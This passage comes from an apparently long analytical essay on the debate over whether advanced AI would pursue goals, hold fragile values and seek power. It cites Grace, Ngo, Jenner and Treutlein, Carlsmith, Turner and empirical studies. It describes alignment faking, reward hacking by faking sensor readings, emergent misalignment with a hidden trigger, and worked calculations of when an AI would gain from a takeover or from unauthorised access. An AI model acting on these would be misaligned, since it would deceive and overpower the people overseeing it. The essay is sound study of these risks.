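- Coherence: it is united behind the plan it judges best. People lack this when they are torn between two desires or keep changing their minds.
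- Flexibility: it adapts its plans when circumstances change. In a group of AI systems, one member might be able to carry out a plan but not to rethink it.

A calculator probably has none of these traits, while a satnav that steers drivers around traffic is slightly consequentialist. Ngo offered the list as a starting point.

The list makes Grace's objection more precise, because a market can encourage some traits without encouraging others. A delivery company would pay for planning and flexibility, since roads close and customers go out. It would gain little from a system that cared about the world in fifty years, but caring on that scale is a large part of what would make an AI seek lasting power.

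Ngo argued that AI systems would develop these six traits only if training selected for them, not simply by becoming intelligent. He thought language models might learn to answer questions no human can answer without having any of them. But he also gave reasons to expect training that does select for them. A system that learns in a complex environment does better if it considers the distant effects of its actions, especially when it has competitors. The broader a job is, the more people gain from giving it to a system that can work out methods nobody taught it. He expected investment to go to the training methods that produce the most agentic systems, as long as serious alignment problems did not appear until late.

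### How strong the pressures are, and how far ahead goals reach

Grace also points out that pressures towards goal-directedness have a finite strength, which nobody has measured. Suppose a rock scores 0 for goal-directedness, a perfect maximiser scores 100, disaster becomes likely at 80 and current systems score 30. A pressure that adds one point a year would take fifty years to reach the danger level, while one that adds ten would take five. The basic case gives reasons to think the pressure exists, but no estimates of its strength, the danger level or how goal-directed current systems are. Without these, nobody can tell whether the pressure will cause a disaster before people have time to respond.

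Even a perfect maximiser has little reason to remake the world unless it cares enough about the distant future. For example, someone who cares only about winning her current timed chess game should not spend her minutes raising money for better chess training. An AI could acquire long-term goals because people trained it to have them, or as a side effect of training on something else. Grace doubts that there is much demand for very long-term goals, since people often plan years ahead but rarely a century.

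Ngo's report gives a reason to expect an AI's goals to become longer-term than those it was trained on. Evolution never selected humans for caring about events several centuries away, yet some people devote their lives to them. An AI that learned its goals on short tasks might extend them in the same way. Developers would also have reason to encourage this, because jobs such as running a company require choices whose effects last for years or decades. The human example shows that goals can extend this way, but not how often this would happen in AIs.

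### A definition based only on behaviour

The most direct reply was Jenner and Treutlein's *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (October 2022). They called a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably ensures that some objective is achieved, whatever happens inside it, so the house-tidier counts. If an AI only suggests plans and people carry them out, the people and the AI together count as one goal-directed system, so the argument also covers an adviser of the kind Drexler described. People want objectives achieved, so on this definition they will certainly build goal-directed systems.

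In this version, the danger comes from how hard the objective is. A system can drive a car across town without doing anything surprising, but a system that reliably achieves something humanity currently can't must use a method nobody has found. Jenner and Treutlein argued that most such methods would include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. They accepted that safe methods should exist, but thought nobody yet knew how to make a system choose them when the objective is hard enough. As people ask for harder and harder things, some system eventually becomes dangerous without being a utility maximiser.

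This answers part of Grace's objection. By her own description, a weak pseudo-agent does not look for new ways to reach its outcome, so it will not cure a disease that no laboratory has managed to cure. That would take a stronger agent, and buyers who prefer predictable products may accept a less predictable one if it could cure cancer.

But the reply also changes the premise. "Goal-directed" now means so little that the first step of the basic case is almost certainly true, and the argument then depends on the claim that unfamiliar methods are usually dangerous. An unforeseen method need not be harmful. The campaign that had eradicated smallpox by 1980 achieved something unprecedented, partly by tracing each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it, a method its planners had not at first relied on. The campaign did seek resources, because it needed money and the help of governments,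 but it did not need control of the world. Likewise, a program that tests a billion molecules on a computer may find a drug that no chemist would have thought of, without the search itself being dangerous.

Treating people and AI as one system has a similar drawback. The people can refuse steps they understand and dislike, which is a reason to expect the system to be safer than an AI acting alone. Jenner and Treutlein can answer that people will not understand every step of a plan that is beyond them. That is plausible, but it is a claim about oversight and does not follow from the definition. They also said they believed hard objectives were dangerous because of intuition rather than precise quantitative arguments. The gap Grace found between the first and second steps of the basic case has therefore moved into the second step, where it is easier to see.

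Their reply about short-term goals has a similar structure. They thought people do have century-long goals, but that much shorter ones are dangerous enough. If a system could take over the world within a year, taking over might be the most natural way to achieve a three-year goal. This is right if the system is that powerful, but a three-year goal gives a system no reason to seek control if gaining it would take thirty years.

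Another reader of Grace's post thought the answer depends on how superintelligent AI comes about. A system that repeatedly rewrites itself should stop only when it can find nothing left to correct, and by then it would also look coherent to humans, who would be less intelligent than it. But if many pseudo-agents design the next generation of pseudo-agents for sale, trust and reliability could matter more than coherence, and progress might favour weaker goals. The AI industry of 2026 looks more like the second case, since companies still train and sell each new model, though AI systems do a growing share of the work.

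### Consistent preferences

Researchers have since begun to measure the strength that nobody had measured in 2022. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have preferences consistent enough for a utility function to describe. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and showed pairs to 23 models. Each model had to pick the outcome it preferred by answering "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and swapped the order of the options to cancel out any habit of picking the first.

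They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome x varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability that the AI prefers x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for instance, the AI should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The better this formula predicts choices the researchers held back, the more closely the AI resembles something with a single ranking of outcomes.

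The fit improved as models became more capable. The largest models showed preference cycles like the fruit shopper's in fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled groups of three outcomes, whereas choosing by coin flip would produce cycles in a quarter of them. The value that larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average value of its possible results. The rankings of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them or placed them among pages of computer code.

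These results are evidence against the idea that language models hold only unrelated opinions, but they are weaker evidence that the models have goals. A model that has read millions of human judgements could rank a kayak below half a million dollars without wanting either. The test also didn't allow answers such as "neither", so it could not directly show the preferential gaps that Thornley thinks a sensible agent may have.

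Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models' rankings matched their decisions by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time. This is a real connection between ranking and choice, but a maximiser would name that option every time, and naming a painting is much easier than working for months to protect one.

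The same researchers tested how much the models value future rewards. They asked them to choose between $1,000 immediately and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of one to sixty months. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which value falls quickly at first and then more slowly. If a reward loses half its value in the first ten months, it keeps one-seventh of its value after sixty months on a hyperbolic curve, but only one sixty-fourth if it keeps halving every ten months. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that larger models place considerable weight on the future. However, the longest delay was five years and the money was imaginary, so the test provides little evidence about whether any model would pursue a long-term goal.

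### Inconsistent errors

A system can have stable preferences and still fail to act on them steadily, as many people do. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this by asking whether AI failures look more like the consistent pursuit of a wrong aim or more like accidents. They gave each question or task to a model at least 30 times and split its errors into two parts:

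error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. An archer whose arrows all land a foot to the left has high bias, while one whose arrows land scattered around the target has high variance. The researchers defined incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 for perfectly consistent errors to 1 for completely inconsistent ones.

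They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on tasks that included science questions, programming and questions about safety. In every setting, incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of its actions. This was not only because harder questions take longer. When the researchers split the attempts at each science question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, although about as many of them were right. The programming tasks showed the same pattern.

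Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The clearest effect of scale came from a toy experiment, in which the researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

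The incoherence measure needs care because it depends on how often a model succeeds. If a model passes a test in a share p of its attempts, its error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Its incoherence, which is variance divided by error, is therefore p. A model that passes 24 times out of 30 scores 0.8, and one that passes 3 times scores 0.1, even if the second fails only because the task is too hard for it. Consistent errors therefore don't prove that a model has a wrong goal, and inconsistent errors don't rule out a goal, since a burglar who tries a different door each night and usually fails still has a steady aim. The comparison of shorter and longer attempts is the most convincing result because success rates were similar in both halves.

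Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. They acknowledged that the main limit of their evidence is that the tasks had clear right answers and they saw no meaningful error in what training had rewarded. If developers reward the wrong thing, capable models could learn to do it very reliably, and bias would account for most of their error. The basic case is largely about that situation. The findings are therefore mostly evidence about whether a system can pursue a goal consistently, and less about whether the goal is a good one.

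They also found that averaging several of o4-mini's answers to the same question partly remedied its inconsistency, with variance falling in proportion to the number of answers. An agent acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't take back an email or a payment and try again. But it can check a plan several times before acting, and developers have strong commercial reasons to make long jobs more reliable.

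### The market in 2026

Grace expected that if the pressures towards goal-directed AI were weak, demand would be mostly for systems like GPT or DALL-E, and anything as agentic as a human would be a small part of the economy. That no longer describes demand, because customers now buy agents that work for hours. By METR's time-horizon measure, the best models can also finish much longer jobs than before. An agent cannot finish a long job without following a coherent plan, so any remaining incoherence has not stopped progress on such jobs.

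In Ngo's terms, the market has strongly favoured planning and flexibility. It has favoured scale less, since most customers want a piece of software or a report within days. Grace described a system that works for Walmart without wider goals, and much of that description still fits ordinary use fairly well.

She also expected such systems to do shocking things only rarely, which is harder to defend after the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had only a limited task, and the attack did not require a goal for the distant future. The attack supports Jenner and Treutlein's view that unforeseen methods can include harmful steps, and it suggests that this can happen even when the objective is within humanity's reach. It does not show that the agents would have kept gathering power after the test.

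The disincentive that Grace described is also visible. OpenAI shelved its next model because it was unreliable, as we would expect if unpredictable agents are worth less than predictable ones. But OpenAI could respond only because its tests revealed the fault, and demand for longer and more independent work has continued. Buyers seem to want agents that plan further ahead and still stay within set limits. Her argument that the market will settle on AI whose goal-directedness is weak enough to be safe holds only if developers can keep agents within those limits as the jobs get longer.

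## How fragile is human value?

The limits that developers put on agents matter most if the agents' goals are bad for people. The basic case holds that they probably will be, partly because of value fragility, the claim that a slightly wrong goal would lead to an almost worthless future. Katja Grace said in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI* that she found this the most hopeful part of the case to dispute.

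### Yudkowsky's claim

Yudkowsky argued in January 2009 that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherits human values reliably and in detail. He was happy to imagine a good future as a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he could not understand. But he thought any good future would come about only if whatever was steering events valued it.

In his boredom example, a mind that lacks boredom but has almost every other human value replays one perfect moment until the end of time. Another mind values the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but doesn't care whether it has really done so. It could feel for ever that it was making discoveries without making any. He also imagined a machine that made real discoveries but had no conscious experience, so nobody enjoyed them, although he was not sure such a machine was possible.

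The human wish for novelty for its own sake is a product of evolution, and other minds may lack it. One might object that any intelligent machine would learn to dislike repetition, because boredom pushes creatures to look for something better. Yudkowsky answered that a machine needs to explore only as long as exploring is worthwhile. For example, someone spending a year in a small town should try several restaurants and then mostly return to the best one.

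Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, defines fragility as the tendency of slightly different value systems to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. Two neighbours who disagree slightly about whether pleasure matters more than achievement may still live in much the same way. But if each could arrange a whole galaxy as well as possible, one might fill it with bliss and the other with difficult projects, and each might think the other's galaxy was wasted.

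### Missing values and slightly wrong values

Grace objected, first in 2019 and again in 2022, that leaving out boredom is a large error because it sets a whole component of value to zero. She compared it to leaving the nose off a face. The result no longer looks like a normal face, but that is little evidence about a face whose nose is slightly too long. Grace thought that, working from memory, a child drawing a face might forget the nose and a person listing human values might forget boredom, but machine-learning systems rarely make that kind of mistake. Almost none of the computer-generated faces she had seen were obviously deformed.

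She guessed that Yudkowsky's examples made more sense in 2009, when the plan seemed closer to writing down human values, and that people remembered the conclusion without revising it when deep learning replaced that plan. She also thought it debatable whether endlessly repeating a very good moment would be so terrible.

Her other objection is that human values cover a region rather than a single point. People would probably still disagree after long reflection, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If an AI's values fell inside that region, the future would be no worse in expectation than one controlled by other people. Someone who finds that prospect terrible would have the same worry without AI.

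Grace drew a larger region around this one, containing values that are worse but that incentives can keep in check. Most malicious people, for example, do little harm most of the time because it isn't in their interest. She expected this outer region to be smaller for very capable AI, but not to vanish. Predicting disaster therefore requires showing that the error in an AI's values will be too large, not just that nobody can align AI perfectly. Nobody knows how large an error would lead to disaster.

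She had some reasons to expect that an AI would learn human values with only a small error. If people also learn their values largely from examples, then the differences between people come from a similar process. Developers can also give a machine more examples than any child gets. She could not think of a convincing catastrophe that would follow from a slight difference in values, such as caring a little more about satisfaction than about joy. One scenario she considered, but did not find convincing, was an AI that took people's inaction as a sign that they wanted the world to stay as it was, and so suppressed every attempt to improve it.

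A commenter on her 2019 post objected that "slight" has no fixed meaning, because two situations that look similar to a machine may be very different to a person, such as a happy crowd and a crowd whose faces are stuck in a smile. Another reader answered that machines can learn which differences matter, just as trained systems recognise speech and images well even though simple rules for doing so are fragile. The commenter replied that nobody could check that a system had learned the right sense of similarity, and that an engineer building the world's longest bridge would want more than records of shorter ones.

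Grace and the commenter were partly answering different questions. Grace was asking what is likely to happen, while the commenter was asking what developers could safely rely on. A good outcome may be likely but still too uncertain for developers to rely on.

### Goals that develop with abilities

Ben Garfinkel also doubted that people's inability to specify their values was as serious a problem as it seemed. Machine learning regularly handles tasks that nobody can specify. No programmer can write down exactly which patterns of coloured dots are pictures of a cat, but a network can learn to recognise cats from labelled examples. So the difficulty of defining human values shows that programmers should not try to write them out by hand, but not that a machine can't learn them.

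In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he returned to his point from 2018 that a system's goals and abilities develop together in training. For example, a robot learning to tidy a house from its owner's approval might at first drop plates and throw away unopened letters. It learns to hold the plates and to leave the letters alone from the same feedback. If it keeps throwing away letters, its makers will consider it bad at tidying and either continue the training or give up, so they never have a highly capable machine that still needs to be given a goal.

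Language models fit this picture only partly. Developers first train a network to predict text, which gives it most of its knowledge and many of its abilities, and only later train it to be a helpful assistant. Much of the ability therefore comes before the intended goal. But the text also contains a lot of information about what people value, so the later training doesn't have to teach human values from scratch.

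Garfinkel's point makes the paperclip story less plausible as a description of how anyone would build AI, but it doesn't guarantee that goals learned in training will still be good in new situations. The robot has learned what its owner approves of in one house, and it might act badly if it were given control of a city.

### Two ways to be nearly right

Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein accepted that value is robust to one kind of small error, but they expected a different kind, and simple mathematics shows how the two differ.

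Let U(s) be the true value of an outcome s, and V(s) the value that an AI has learned to give it. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε, so that |U(s) − V(s)| ≤ ε for every outcome. Let a be the best outcome according to U, and b the outcome the AI chooses because it is the best according to V. Then:

1. U(b) ≥ V(b) − ε, because the AI overrates b by at most ε.
2. V(b) ≥ V(a), because the AI chose b when it could have had a.
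3. V(a) ≥ U(a) − ε, because the AI underrates a by at most ε.

Together these give U(b) ≥ U(a) − 2ε, so the AI's choice is worse than the best outcome by at most 2ε. If ε is 3, for example, the best outcome might have a true value of 100 and a learned value of 97, while another has a true value of 95 and a learned value of 98. The AI chooses the second and loses 5 points, which is within the limit of 6. Greater intelligence does not raise this limit, because the AI can at most maximise V.

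In another example, the AI has learned the exact values of 999 out of 1,000 outcomes, and those values are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The last outcome has a true value of 0, but the AI rates it at 150. The AI's average error is only 0.15 points, a twentieth of the error allowed in the first example. It still chooses the worthless outcome and loses all 100 points that the best outcome would have given. A developer who checked 100 outcomes at random would have a 90 per cent chance of missing the mistake.

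The harm in this example comes from combining the mistake with a thorough search. A system that chose at random would pick the worthless outcome once in a thousand times. One that chose at random among its ten highest-rated outcomes would pick it one time in ten, and would average a true value of nearly 90. The maximiser picks it every time. The fragility of value therefore depends on how hard the AI optimises as well as on how well it has learned human values, so doubts about the strength of AI systems' goals also bear on the fragility argument.

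### Rewards for looking good

The arithmetic doesn't show that training will produce mistakes of the second kind. Jenner and Treutlein had reason to expect them because people can reward only what they can see. Their example was an AI that tampers with its sensors so that the readings look good.

People could train a system to guard a painting by checking the camera feed each morning and rewarding the system if the painting is there. On ordinary nights, the feed is accurate, so the reward is right. But the system could also earn the reward by letting a thief take the painting and putting a photograph of it in front of the camera. The reward is correct in all the easy cases but badly wrong in a case that takes skill to bring about. More of the same training would not correct it, because the photograph would fool people each time.

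This is a direct reply to Grace's argument about the region of human values. People disagree about a great deal, but almost anyone who wanted the painting safe would object to the photograph if they found out about it. An objective that rewards looking good can therefore match people's judgements in training and still lie outside the region. For the same reason, Jenner and Treutlein thought it would be unsafe to optimise even a perfect prediction of which outcomes people would say they preferred.

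Their argument replaces a vague worry about imprecision with a specific way training could go wrong, and the danger grows as systems get better at fooling people. The argument is weaker where people can check by other means, such as walking into the gallery. They also allowed that things might turn out well because training with a flawed reward may not produce an agent that seeks the reward, just as a pupil rewarded with marks may come to love history and not care about marks.

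A mild version of the problem has occurred in a widely used product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter its users. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the training that had limited flattery. The reward favoured what pleased people over what was good for them. Users noticed quickly and OpenAI could reverse the change, but a failure that looks like success is harder to reverse.

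### The most facelike face

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, dismissed Grace's comparison with faces. He said it would interest him only when an image that a machine rated as maximally facelike actually looked human.

The dispute is easiest to follow with a common type of image generator made of two networks. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into pictures, and the other, the discriminator, scores how much each picture looks like a real photograph. Users normally take a sample from the generator, and it usually looks like a person. One commenter on Grace's post set all the random numbers to zero, which should produce something like the generator's most typical face, and got a normal one.

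Soares instead had in mind a search through all possible images for the one that gets the highest score from a network that recognises faces. Such searches on image classifiers tend to produce noise and strange patterns, because the network was never trained on such images and can score them far too high. These inflated scores are the second kind of error from the arithmetic above, and a thorough search finds them.

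Jenner and Treutlein thought searching for high-scoring outputs was closer than sampling to what people would want from advanced AI. Sampling can reproduce the quality of existing examples, but there are no examples of superhuman work to copy. Someone who wants a brilliant essay doesn't want the most probable one, so a system has to aim for a high score on some measure of quality.

Another commenter answered that agents do not normally try to maximise the signals inside their own heads. A person who wants friends doesn't search for whatever would most strongly trigger the part of the brain that recognises friends. An image designed to excite a human's face-recognition circuits as much as possible might also look grotesque, but people manage well without looking for one.

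When asked about the objection on the podcast Hear This Idea, Grace said that people will use the sampled image if it looks right and the maximised one looks wrong. But she agreed that a system that behaved well under human control, then escaped and started maximising, would be cause for concern.

The faces are good evidence that machines can learn a complicated concept from examples. Whether the learned concept remains reliable depends on how developers use it. A system that imitates good human work resembles the face generator, while one that tries millions of plans and keeps whichever scores highest is closer to Soares's search. Language-model developers use both methods, first training models to imitate text and then rewarding high-scoring answers. Faces are also an unusually easy case, because anyone can see that a green face is wrong, whereas people may not recognise a bad plan for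 society even after studying it.

### Understanding values and acting on them

An AI could predict human judgements accurately and still pursue something else, just as a fraudster may understand what his victims want without caring whether they get it. Jenner and Treutlein thought an advanced system might well know that it was not doing what people wanted. That knowledge would make no difference unless someone found a way to make the system act on its best understanding of what people want.

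Evidence that machines understand people therefore addresses only half of the worry. It does weaken the old comparison to a literal-minded genie that is asked to get someone to a café as quickly as possible and delivers them dead. Chatbots rarely misunderstand a request so badly. Grace compared a trained system to a genie that has watched someone make many pleasant trips to the café and then arranges another. In familiar conditions, such a genie does what the person wants whether or not it cares about them.

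In the worst version of the problem, a system acquires its own goals during training, realises it is being trained, and pretends to have the goals its trainers want. Training would then reward the pretence and do little to shape its real goals, which could be almost anything. Grace conceded that this would probably make the error unacceptably large, but thought the error might be very small if developers could avoid creating such systems.

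In her podcast interview she questioned why pretending would help the system. The usual answer is that it would behave well to survive, but training changes the network either way. To protect its goals, it would have to know which changes it preferred, and that may require detailed knowledge of its own workings. Good behaviour might lead to smaller changes or an earlier end to training, but she was unsure what further training would do to the real goals if they no longer affected behaviour.

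She also noticed that language models of the time reasoned better when they wrote out their steps, which suggested that they would struggle to reason secretly about something else at the same time. Later models may need to write down less of their reasoning. Her doubts show that the story needs more detail, but she said she did not know the technical arguments well enough to reject it.

### Bad code and bad values

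Later tests of language models support parts of both views. Mazeika and colleagues, who found increasingly consistent rankings in models' preferences, also asked models to choose between outcomes that involved different numbers of people from different countries. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Its answer would be unlikely to show this preference if someone asked it directly whether all lives were equal. A system can therefore sound human in ordinary conversation and still give odd answers to comparisons that its trainers probably never checked. However, the choices were forced and hypothetical, and the researchers did not show that GPT-4o would act on this preference.

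In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported a more surprising failure. They gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code without mentioning that it has a security flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions on unrelated subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

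The retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected. These included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions that they had fixed in advance, the retrained model's rate was about 6 per cent, which is probably a better guide to how widespread the change was.

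The researchers also trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone was not enough to cause the change, and the apparent intention behind it seems to have mattered. They trained another model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared. Without the phrase, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.1 per cent of the time, so someone who tested it without knowing the phrase would probably have thought it safe.

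These results are evidence against the idea that a narrow mistake in training will produce an equally narrow mistake in values. A few thousand examples of one kind of bad behaviour affected the model's answers on subjects unrelated to programming. The experiment also suggests that a model can understand human values without acting on them, because this one presumably still knew what most people think of slavery.

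The results give some support to Grace as well. The model seems to have learned good and bad conduct as connected wholes, so that training it on careless or malicious code led to other bad conduct too. If so, the effects of training on good conduct might also spread beyond the examples. The bad answers resembled those of human villains and were nothing like the aims of a paperclip maximiser. The researchers deliberately trained the model on harmful examples, so the experiment doesn't show how often well-intended training goes wrong. It also doesn't show that the model had lasting goals, because the researchers tested its answers and not its long-term behaviour.

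### Who loses if value is fragile

Even a large error in an AI's values need not be permanent. In 2019 Grace argued that the damage depends on how quickly AI systems gain influence compared with how quickly people can correct them. Law, social pressure and individual campaigners already restrain people and companies whose aims conflict with the common good. If AI became a large part of the economy without suddenly taking control, people could keep modifying and replacing it. She thought that by the time correction became impossible, AI might be well enough aligned to produce a wonderful future, even if not the best one imaginable.

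Carlsmith distinguishes Yudkowsky's original claim, which was about how good the future would be after a superintelligent system had taken control, from an explanation of why the system would take control. Carlsmith thinks that where taking over would be extremely easy, by many different methods, the usual argument for expecting a takeover does not depend on human value being fragile. Some people expect even an AI with exactly the right values to take control, for everyone's benefit.

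Fragility also matters, less obviously, when taking over would be difficult and risky, because the AI then has to compare the gamble with leaving humans in charge. Its own values may be fragile too, in which case it could see little value in a future run by humans. If it rates a future under its own control at 100 and a failed takeover at 0, an attempt with a 60 per cent chance of success has an expected value of 60. The AI should then leave humans in charge if it rates a future run by them at 90, but attempt the takeover if it rates that future at 5.

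On Carlsmith's definition, an AI whose values are close to human ones could still give the low rating, because it might see almost no value in what humans would eventually build. Within Grace's region of tolerable values, people and the AI must therefore be able to accept each other's aims. Carlsmith suggests that credible commitments to share power could help, because an AI with somewhat different values would then have more to gain from humans staying in control.

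## Would most goals lead an AI to seek power?

An AI deciding whether to take control or leave humans in charge would judge both options by its own goal. According to the classical argument, the details of that goal hardly matter, because nearly every goal gives the AI a reason to gain power.

The argument that most goals would lead an AI to seek power combines the orthogonality thesis, that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, with instrumental convergence, that the same few means help with most goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives Bostrom's list of these means: preserving oneself, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. The conclusion is that a highly capable AI will probably seek power, whatever its goal.

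Philosophers have questioned both claims. Bales and colleagues report an argument by Müller and Cannon that an AI intelligent enough to threaten humanity could also reflect on its goals, and so might not keep an arbitrary one. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without such reflection. An AI might also pursue some items on Bostrom's list but not others. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that an AI might avoid improving itself because it could not be sure of controlling the goals of its improved successor.

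### Aeroplanes with open windows

Even if both claims are true, the conclusion does not follow. Orthogonality is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and instrumental convergence is about what most possible goals have in common. Neither is about which goals people will build into machines, or train into them by accident.

Garfinkel made this objection in his interview with 80,000 Hours, using the example of an aeroplane. If an aeroplane has 50 windows that can each be open or shut, there are 2⁵⁰ possible arrangements, more than a thousand trillion, and every window is shut in only one of them. Passengers can still expect every window to be shut, because engineers choose the design and want the windows shut. Someone who reasoned from the number of possible designs would wrongly expect to fly with a window open.

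The inference could still hold, depending on how training selects goals. Training might leave the choice of goal largely open. Suppose that 99 per cent of a million possible goals favour seeking power, and that only 200 of the million would produce the behaviour that trainers reward. We can't tell from the 99 per cent figure how many of those 200 favour seeking power. Training may have eliminated mostly power-seeking goals, because trainers punish power-seeking behaviour, or it may have eliminated mostly harmless ones. A defender of the argument has to show that power-seeking goals are common among the 200 and that training does not favour the harmless ones among them.

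The other possibility is that training actively favours power-seeking. Resources help with many tasks, so a system that is rewarded whenever it gathers them might come to seek them for their own sake. This has happened on a small scale. Bales and colleagues describe a program that learned to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters. It picked up shields for protection, and kept collecting them where there were no monsters. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of a program that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests.

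Thorstad, a philosopher who is sceptical of the argument, replies that these were very simple systems. He expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems train on a wider range of situations, and says that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys would be an error. He also asked GPT-4o about an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI seeking a cure for cancer gives everyone tumours so that it can run trials faster. GPT-4o said it would not do this, on moral grounds. The refusal is good evidence that the model understands what people want, but weak evidence about what a much more capable system would do.

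### The price of taking over

Grace separately objected that even if an AI's goal did favour gaining power, power might be too hard to get to be worth pursuing. She gives the example of wanting some good romance in her life. Control of the universe would probably help with that if it took no effort to get, but it is so hard to get that she spends almost none of her time pursuing it. The same is true of nearly all human goals. AI may make taking over easier, but it would have to be so much easier that a ridiculous plan became the obvious one. Grace points out that how much easier it would be is an empirical question.

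A small calculation shows what the answer depends on. Let v be what an AI expects to achieve by ordinary work, G what it would achieve with complete control, p the chance that an attempt to take control succeeds, and c the cost of trying. Assume that after a failed attempt people switch it off and it achieves nothing more. The attempt is then worth making only if

pG − c > v, which means p > (v + c)/G.

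Suppose an AI runs a delivery company for ten years and cares only about how many parcels it delivers. It would deliver 80 million through ordinary work. Preparing a takeover would take up lorries and computers it could have used to deliver 5 million parcels.

| Parcels delivered with complete control | Chance of success at which a takeover becomes the better plan |
|---|---|
| 100 million, because customers want no more | 85 per cent |
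| 400 million | About 21 per cent |
| 10 billion, because the AI keeps ordering parcels itself | Just under 1 per cent |

In the first row, a takeover would become pointless if preparing for it meant giving up 25 million parcels instead of 5 million, because even certain success would leave the AI worse off. In the last row, the same increase would hardly matter. The argument is therefore much stronger for goals that no amount of resources could satisfy. As an alternative, Grace describes an AI that tries to increase Amazon's market share, more or less within the law. In this scenario, people buy huge amounts from Amazon and wonder whether it is too much, but killing everyone never looks like the AI's best strategy.

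One reader replied that Grace's threshold was too high, since an AI could be dangerous without taking over the universe. A few world leaders can already destroy most of humanity with nuclear weapons, and an AI might only have to influence one of them or interfere with a radar system. This makes a catastrophe easier to cause, but an AI would still need a goal that a nuclear war would serve.

The formula also applies to much smaller gains in power. Suppose the delivery AI could use a rival's computers without permission to deliver 84 million parcels instead of 80 million, with a 2 per cent chance that someone notices and switches it off before it has delivered anything. Its expected total would be about 82.3 million, so it should use them. An AI can therefore have a reason to take access that nobody has given it even if it has no reason to take over the world. Grace's objection is strong against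 the danger of takeover but does little against the danger of unauthorised access.

### A theorem about keeping options open

In 2019, Turner, Smith and colleagues set out to prove mathematically that most goals favour power in a certain kind of simplified world. Rohin Shah, who also criticised coherence arguments, was a co-author of their paper, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. A revised version appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2021.

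The theorem applies to a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the next state or the probabilities of several possible next states. A reward function gives every state a number, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 determines how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the theorem assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy, one that gets as much reward as possible.

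Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to get what it wants from there, over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V\*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent has no control over where it already is. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

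A robot with three possible states illustrates this. It starts at a desk and can stay there, move to a charger and back as often as it likes, or switch itself off permanently. If it aims to maximise its average reward over an unlimited future, it should go to the state with the highest reward and stay there. If the three rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the switched-off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. The desk has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three, because the robot can still reach all three states from there.

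Now take any three different rewards, such as 1, 2 and 3. There are six ways to assign them to the states.

| Desk | Charger | Off | Where the robot ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Desk |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Desk |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Charger |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Charger |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Off |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Off |

The robot avoids being off in four cases out of six. With 99 places to work instead of two, it would avoid being off in 99 per cent of cases. More generally, if one choice leads to a set of possible futures containing a copy of everything another choice offers, then for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the first choice as favour the second. In Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while one who stays alive can reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones very different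 from the game's own scoring.

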